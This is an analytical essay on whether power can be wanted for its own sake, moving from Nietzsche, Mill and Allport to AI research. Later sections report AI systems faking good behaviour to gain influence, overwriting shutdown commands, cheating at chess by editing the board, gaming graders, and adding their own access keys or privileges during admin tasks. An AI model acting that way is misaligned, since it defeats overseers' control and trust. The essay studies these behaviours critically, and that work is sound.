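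The occupancy agent resembles Nietzsche's living thing more closely. It uses its abilities, takes some risks when it has enough energy, and survives only so that it can go on moving. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the principle as inverting the usual picture, in which curiosity evolved to help animals obtain rewards. Nietzsche similarly inverted the usual view of self-preservation. However, the occupancy agent maximizes the variety of its actions, not their difficulty. It would have no preference between nine easy moves and nine hard ones if the same future followed each.

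Luc Steels's autotelic principle is probably the closest to Reginster's will to power among the designs that Salge and colleagues survey. An agent that follows it tries to keep its learning challenging but not overwhelming, so it would lose interest in a rock face once it had learned to climb it. But this agent seeks difficulty, and may have very little power over anything.

### Does the power still have to be for something?

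Empowerment avoids Clark's difficulty, that power must be power to get something else, because it counts the outcomes an agent can bring about, whether or not the agent wants them. The agent in the corner has a definite aim, to reach a square with a higher score, and can succeed or fail. So an agent can have power as its only basic aim, at least if empowerment is a kind of power.

Empowerment is an odd kind of power, however, because it treats all distinguishable outcomes alike. A prisoner who can set a lamp in his cell to any of 1,000 visible levels of brightness has 9.97 bits of empowerment from the lamp. A free woman choosing among eight careers has 3 bits from that choice. Almost everyone would say that she has more power, because careers matter more to people than shades of light do. The example could be fixed by having the sensors register careers and ignore lamps, but that would require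 a judgement about what matters.

Designers make such judgements whenever they build one of these agents. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the designer can give an agent a sensor that picks out the parts of the future the agent "seeks to control". In the tests with the box, an agent that could push the box but not see it had no reason to go near it. The number of steps the agent looks ahead also matters. An agent in the middle of a cell three squares wide has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field, because both can reach 5 squares. In two steps, the agent in the cell can reach 9 squares and the agent in the field can reach 13.

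How much power is worth having may also depend on how much energy it takes. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring empowerment per joule. Suppose one robot can reach 16 states for 2 joules, and another can reach 64 for 6 joules. The second has more empowerment (6 bits against 4), but the first has more per joule (2 bits against 1). An agent that maximised this ratio would turn down power that took too much energy, so it would not seek as much power as it could get.

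The formal agents therefore show that having power as an only aim is coherent, but not that anyone could want only power in the ordinary sense. Power in that sense depends on which outcomes matter, and an agent that cares only about power has no view about that, so its designer supplies one by choosing its sensors. Living things also have senses that register some changes and miss others. Salge and colleagues suggest that evolution may have shaped both these senses and animals' behaviour to increase empowerment, because keeping options open is usually good for survival and reproduction. They hypothesise that animals without a more specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, though they say the evidence is not conclusive. An animal that behaves this way only when it isn't hungry, frightened or looking for a mate has other aims besides power.

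### Nick Land's claim

The British philosopher Nick Land goes further and claims that power and similar goods are the only real ends. He accepts Omohundro's list of basic AI drives but says that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes", in a blog post that Pollack quotes at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. Land rejects the orthogonality thesis and holds that nature has only ever produced ends by exaggerating means. That is a claim about where ends come from, and it could be true even of a father who now wants his child to do well for the child's own sake.

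An excerpt from Urbanomic's *Artificial Will* draws a similar conclusion from Nietzsche. Whatever an intelligent system wants, it needs means such as resources and better thinking, which Nietzsche calls power. The excerpt infers that acquiring these means is the true end of intelligence. The inference fails because something can be necessary for every goal without being anyone's goal. Pollack notes that a person who wants to read *Hamlet* must first learn to read, but it doesn't follow that she reads *Hamlet* in order to be literate.

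A better argument for Land's conclusion is that agents who want resources as an end in themselves will be better at getting them, so the most capable agents will all be like this. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, an encyclopaedia page edited by Yudkowsky and others, replies by comparing an agent that hoards resources with one that gathers them to make paperclips. Both have to find matter, build probes to fetch it, and lay rails to carry titanium to where they build the probes. At every stage, both must avoid steps that would spoil later ones. Laying rails is no harder if the matter will eventually become paperclips, so almost all the planning is the same. Even if checking its plans against a more complicated goal took 5 percent more computation, a capable agent could spare it.

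This reply is convincing about ability, but a small disadvantage could matter more in a long competition. Suppose two agents start with equal resources. The hoarder's resources grow by 50 percent a year, and the other agent's grow by 47.5 percent because of its extra checking. After ten years the hoarder has about 18 percent more, and after a hundred years it has more than five times as much. An agent that spends resources on its goal during the competition will fall behind faster, though a patient paperclip maker could put off making paperclips until it had won. Competition could therefore favour hoarders over agents that have to keep spending, such as one that feeds people every day. This would happen only if the competition lasted and nobody could stop it. It would also show only that hoarders tend to win such contests, since the agents they defeated would have had real purposes too.

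## Can a means to other ends become an end in itself?

Mill argues in *Utilitarianism* that people can come to want a means for its own sake, as misers do when they keep saving money long after they have run out of things they want to buy. Money is at first no more attractive than a heap of shiny pebbles, he says, and people want it only for what it buys. But once they associate it with everything they enjoy, some want to own it more than they want to spend it, and this desire can grow while their other desires fade.

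Mill thinks power works much like money, except that power also seems to give some pleasure by nature. He still attributes most of its attraction to how greatly it helps people get other things. Because people associate power with those things, some want it more than anything else. They want it as an end, but on Mill's account this desire comes mostly from earlier desires for other things.

Mill had to reconcile the desire for power for its own sake with his doctrine that people desire nothing but happiness. He says that power becomes part of the happiness of those who desire it this way, as music is part of a music lover's. This stretches the word "happiness" well beyond its usual meaning, but his explanation of how the desire arises doesn't depend on that broad sense.

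The psychologist Gordon Allport called the process by which a means becomes an end in itself "functional autonomy". In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argues that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, just as a tree no longer feeds on its seed. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living may become a rich banker and still long for the sea. A businessman who has been secure for years may work himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on with his plans.

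Allport also cites experiments in which behaviour outlasted its original reward. Rats that would learn a habit only when hungry often performed it when full. Rats that knew a long route to their food kept using it for a time after learning a short one. People who worked faster for a bonus kept up the pace when the bonus stopped. But the rats' persistence doesn't show that they wanted to take the long route. Mill himself observes that people can go on doing from habit what they no longer desire.

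The psychologist William McDougall objected that if habits turned into drives, the most practised habits would be the strongest drives, yet people normally walk and get dressed for some other purpose. Allport accepts this and limits his claim to skills that people have not yet perfected. A learner, for example, is eager to drive a car, but with experience drives just to get somewhere. Allport thinks interests such as science or a craft last because nobody finishes them.

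Power seems a good candidate for a lasting interest of this kind, since there is usually more of it to gain. But Allport's theory implies that an official with complete, unchallenged control of a small archive would lose interest in controlling it. In this respect his theory is close to Reginster's reading of Nietzsche, in which a person wants to be overcoming resistance and needs new resistance once she succeeds.

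Allport thought that functional autonomy also answers Hobbes's argument for a war of all against all, because children start out selfish but their motives can change completely. He describes a mother who looks after an unwanted baby because she fears what the neighbours will say, and who later loves the child however much hardship this brings her. The same process could make other people love power, so it gives less reason to fear Hobbes's war in some cases and more in others.

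### Two levels of explanation

Natural selection can turn a means into an end over many generations, as association does within one life. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, mention that biologists explain the desires for food and play this way. Both desires seem to be built in, although eating and playing contribute only indirectly to genetic fitness. Children would not play if they first had to work out that playing today would help them raise a family in 20 years.

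A taste for status could have a similar history if people of high rank once had more surviving children than others. A childless man of 70 who doesn't want a family may still care very much about who chairs the bowls club.

The man would then want power for its own sake, even though a biologist would explain the trait as a means to having descendants. If a clinic offered him descendants without the chairmanship, he would still want the chairmanship. His present desire predicts how he would respond to such an offer, while the trait's history helps predict which other people or animals are likely to have it. His desire for power could be a basic drive, unlike the miser's derived love of money, though the two might look the same from the outside.

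### When the reward itself contains a mistake

Designers of an AI system can turn a means into an end without intending to. A common way to train a system is to show people two pieces of behaviour, ask which is better, and have a program infer how much reward each situation deserves. But people consider what will happen next when they choose. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she likes vegetables will cook more of them when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

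The paper's main example is a model with three states, which an invented story makes easier to follow. An assistant maintains a hospital's computers and spends most of its time waiting. Each minute it waits, it has a 1 percent chance of being able to take the administrator's password. It loses 1 point for each minute it holds the password, because nurses can't log in meanwhile. After a minute it can use the password to install an update worth 20 points and then go back to waiting. A full cycle takes 102 minutes on average and yields 19 points, or about 0.19 a minute.

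Suppose the people who judge the assistant approve when it takes the password, because they know what usually follows. The program infers that holding the password is worth 1, when its true value is −1. By this estimate, a full cycle yields 21, or about 0.21 a minute, but holding the password and never installing anything yields 1 a minute. An assistant that maximises the inferred reward will therefore keep the password forever. It would do the same if the inferred value were only 0.2.

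Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst possible behaviour in their model if the real goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again. They also describe a real case in which researchers trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could keep collecting the inferred reward for being on the ladder, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

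They suggest that a system could come to treat staying on as an end in the same way. If its operators want it to shut down, and it receives reward for steps towards shutting down, it may keep taking those steps without ever finishing. But a system that stays on to collect more reward is still using its survival as a means. It would treat survival as an end only if it wanted to stay on even when there was no reward left to collect.

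### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, who helped prove the theorems about robots and doors, has argued that training can produce a wish for power even when the reward contains no mistake. People will want AI systems that complete tasks reliably on their own, so their training will reinforce whatever behaviour completes tasks. Many tasks involve gaining power, such as money, computing time or access to accounts, so training will repeatedly reward the systems for gaining it. Turner concludes that this may strengthen a tendency to gain power for the system's own sake, as well as for the user's. He calls this likely in one version of the argument and gives it only a decent chance in another.

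The earlier steps are plausible if passwords and budgets count as power, but the last step is doubtful. When a system succeeds, training makes whatever produced the success more likely to happen again. But a system might have obtained a password because the task required it, or because it obtains any password it can. If it succeeds either way, the success alone doesn't determine which tendency becomes stronger.

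Suppose a system trains on 1,000 tasks, and extra access helps with 900 of them and makes no difference to the rest. A system that always takes extra access will do as well as one that takes it only when it helps. If extra access instead ruins the other 100 tasks, perhaps by triggering a security lockout, the system that always takes it will fail those tasks, and training will push it to be more selective. Turner's argument is therefore strongest when surplus power does no harm during training. The agent that collected keys and ignored the chests they opened was trained where keys were scarce, so it rarely had spare keys to leave alone.

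Turner compares the process to the way chatbots may learn to flatter. Across many tasks, people who rate a chatbot's answers tend to approve of those that agree with them. Training may then reinforce agreeing with the user as an end in itself.

Turner also distinguishes a weak tendency to seek power from a strong one. A system with the weak tendency reserves slightly more computing time than it needs, negotiates too aggressively and moves a little of the user's money into its own wallet. All of these except the theft could pass for honest mistakes, and Turner considers the weak tendency wasteful but not dangerous. A system with the strong tendency might copy itself to another computer in case something happened to the original, and explain that this would help it serve the user.

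The system would keep finding reasons to have more power, and it might even believe them, like an aggressive man who sincerely thinks that a distracted cashier has provoked him. It would not need a secret plan against humanity to do this, and it might care about people in other ways.

Turner makes two predictions, which he admits are imprecise. He expects that systems able to act on their own will be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals. He also expects them to seek power in situations unlike those they trained in, and not as part of any larger plan.

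### Habit or want?

The essayist Gwern replied that he saw no difference between this and the ordinary instrumental pursuit of power. A good agent keeps some savings and buys a little spare computing time, even if it can't say what it will need them for, much as people buy insurance. He thought that both of Turner's predictions already seemed true, and that anyone would expect them of a flexible system that has to handle many kinds of tasks. An agent also has to stop deliberating at some point and act. A muscle serves a person's purposes when it contracts, even though it has no knowledge of them.

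According to another participant's paraphrase of his reply, Turner attributes the wish for power to the whole system. He doesn't think the parts that training strengthens are small agents with wishes of their own, or that they are carrying out a larger plan that happens to require power. This resembles Katsafanas's view that a drive is a pattern in what a person wants, not a little person inside her.

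Gwern is right that Turner's predictions don't separate the two views. A system skilled at gaining power as a means would also be easy to steer towards it. A general habit of caution would carry over into unfamiliar situations even without a plan behind it.

Other observations could distinguish wanting something as a means from wanting it as an end. Suppose an agent needs eight rented computers for an experiment worth $100, and reserves a ninth as a spare for $5. There is a 10 percent chance that one of the eight will fail and ruin the experiment, so the spare saves $10 on average and is worth having. Then the rental company guarantees to replace any broken computer instantly. The spare is now a waste of $5, and an agent that wanted it only as insurance will stop reserving it once the agent understands the guarantee.

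An agent with a fixed habit might go on reserving the spare computer for a while. But if the company removed the button for reserving spares, the agent could no longer act on the habit. An agent that wanted computers for their own sake would look for another way to get one. It might ask a colleague to reserve it, or divide the experiment in two so that each half qualified for extra machines. Allport uses a similar criterion when he says that a motive gets around obstacles and holds conflicting impulses in check, which he thinks a mere reflex doesn't do.

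So Turner's view and Gwern's differ observably, though the difference may appear only when somebody changes the circumstances. Even then, an experimenter could mistake distrust for a desire for power for its own sake. An agent that didn't believe the guarantee would also look for a ninth computer, just as a ruler who never feels safe keeps conquering. The experimenter would have to find out separately what the agent expected.

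### Christiano's influence-seeking patterns

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a related danger in *What failure looks like* (2019). Some patterns tend to expand their own influence, and his examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. If nothing suppresses or competes with them, they can come to dominate the larger systems they belong to. Machine learning searches through a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence and understood its situation would also score well, because scoring well would get people to use and trust it.

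Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he considers it very plausible that it would do so by default. One reason to worry is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while its designers' intended goal is a much narrower target. One reason for hope is that training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to fake good behavior convincingly. But if it still understood the intended goal imperfectly when it became that clever, a slight increase in its wish for influence could improve its score as much as a better understanding of the goal.

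Turner's argument requires much less cleverness from the system than Christiano's does. Turner's system gains power because doing so worked before, whereas Christiano's behaves well during training because it expects to gain influence later. Christiano's argument also doesn't require the system to want power as an end. A system that wanted influence in order to calculate more digits of pi would have the same reason to behave well in training and would be just as hard to detect.

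Systems that seek influence are difficult to detect because they will try to pass any test. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem helpful and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano thinks suppressing such systems requires knowledge they lack, which is harder to get as they become more capable than the people testing them.

### What language models say they prefer

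Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. A model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers varied the order of the options and looked for a single ranking that fitted each model's answers. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest preferred one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first in less than 1 percent of possible cases.

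The researchers then scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and compared these scores with the models' preferences. Scores for non-coercive power correlated moderately with the models' preferences, about equally in small and large models. Larger models tended strongly to reject outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, though a few capable models still favoured them.

These correlations don't show that any model wants power as an end. A model might choose property rights for AIs because it thinks they are fair, or because they would let an AI do something else that it values. The researchers' results give reason to take the second possibility seriously. The researchers gave the models 20 small scenarios in which one situation was more likely than another to lead to a good result. Larger models valued the earlier situations roughly according to their likely results,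 as someone who treated them as means would. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

The models may also have learned from text what an AI is supposed to say. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar preferences, and they suspect overlapping training data is the reason. If so, a liking for power might come from the many stories and essays about AIs that want it. A role learned from text can still affect behaviour. When models answered open questions in their own words, the largest chose the option they had ranked highest more than 60 percent of the time. But a model gives up nothing when it chooses a letter or names a painting to save from a fire. A better test would offer it control that serves no other end and require it to give something up in return, as economists have done with people.

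Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can start talking about power after training unrelated to power. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes that the user had not requested and was not told about. The model then sometimes answered unrelated questions by saying that AIs should enslave humans. A model trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a class did not develop this tendency. *School of Reward Hacks*, by Mia Taylor and colleagues, reported a related result the same year. After training on harmless examples of gaming a grading standard, GPT-4.1 sometimes wrote fantasies about being a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down.

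Neither set of training examples taught the models to gain power, so Turner's mechanism doesn't explain these results. It seems more likely that the models learned the character of a deceitful or untrustworthy AI from the examples, and filled in the rest of its behavior based on how such characters act in their earlier training text. The experiment with the class supports this, because the code was equally insecure and only the apparent motive for writing it differed.

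### What they do when they have the chance

Experimenters have more often watched for specific acts, such as resisting shutdown. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one experiment in which models solving a series of maths problems were instructed partway through to shut themselves down. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. In another experiment, models playing chess against a strong program occasionally cheated by changing the board, especially after being told that they could not win by normal play.

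Changing the board helps a model win, and staying on helps it finish the problems. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, explains such behaviour as the result of pursuing a goal with suitable tools and an awareness of the situation, without any survival instinct. Even this explanation may attribute too much strategy to the models. According to *Instrumental Choices* (2026), later analysis suggested that ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording explain much of the resistance to shutdown. A model told both to finish the problems and to stop may just be following the wrong instruction.

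A newer test checks whether models take power they don't need. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them ten maintenance tasks in a row. For example, a model asked to set up secure remote logins was counted as seeking power if it also added its own key, so that it could return later with full control. So was a model that gave itself unlimited privileges when it only had to create an account for an auditor. Other language models judged the records, and the researchers used human judgements to correct for their errors.

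Azarm and colleagues also tried to separate a model's own tendencies from the pressure it was under. In some runs they warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70 percent of the tests, and in some they told it they would review its work for shortcuts. Across 2,800 tasks, they estimate that the models sought power in 0 to about 5 percent of cases, depending on the model. When they explicitly prompted models to seek power, their method detected the power-seeking every time. They found more cases of models gaming the tests or resisting changes to their goals than of models seeking power.

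This is evidence against a strong and general wish for power in these models, at least in ordinary maintenance work. It is much less informative about Turner's weak tendency. Each model did about 400 tasks. If the tasks were independent of one another, a model that overreached on average once in every 200 would have about a 13 percent chance of never overreaching in 400. The same model would overreach about 50 times in 10,000 tasks outside the laboratory.

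The cases the judges did flag are hard to interpret. The models could see the names of the tasks still to come, so one that kept extra access may have been preparing for the next task, or it may have copied a common but careless way of configuring a server. The researchers could learn more by repeating the final task after telling the model that it is the last, and by giving the model an easy way to return any access it no longer needed.

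### Taking away the reason

If an agent collects passwords only to finish a job, its operators can stop it by cancelling the job or by making sure the job will succeed without the passwords. Neither measure will stop an agent that wants passwords for their own sake. If its job is cancelled, it may look for another one that requires passwords. If an agent has both motives, these measures will make it collect fewer passwords but won't stop it.

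This remedy is also a test, but only of the goals that the operators know about. Suppose a programming assistant has a hidden goal of calculating pi. It will keep collecting computers for that goal after its programming work is finished, and its operators may conclude that it values computers for their own sake. Persistence is therefore weaker evidence that an agent values power for its own sake when the agent is an AI system with unknown goals than when its designers wrote power into its formula.

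Feedback on behaviour has a similar limitation. Turner points out that a system which gains power temporarily for a task can take the same actions as one which gains power for its own sake. Rewarding those actions may strengthen either motive, but a trainer who punishes them all will get a system that can't do the work, since users often want it to obtain money or access for them.

Varying the situations would help. Trainers could offer a system access it had no use for, with a penalty for taking it. The penalty would have to be small, because a large one would also deter a system with only a weak taste for power, like the trader who slightly liked owning vans.

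Designers can also correct some mistaken rewards directly. Marklund and colleagues cite a method that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999 for rewarding progress without changing which behaviour is best. In the hospital, designers would give the assistant a bonus of 1 when it takes the password and deduct 1 when it gives the password up. A full cycle is again worth 19, and the assistant loses 1 for each minute it holds the password, as it should. But designers can do this only if they know which part of the reward is for progress. When a program has inferred the whole reward from people's choices, people may not know how much of it is for means and how much is for ends.

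Turner would like trainers to give feedback on what happens inside a system as well as on what it does. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, tries to tell from an agent's internal states whether it wants to continue as an end in itself or only as a means. He expects the parts of those states to depend on one another more strongly in the first case. He measured this dependence with a quantity borrowed from quantum physics, and reports that it identified every agent correctly in a simple grid world. He could check the results because he knew each agent's objective in advance. Developers don't know a language model's objectives in this way, so they could not tell whether the same measurement had detected a wish to continue or some other difference between two models.
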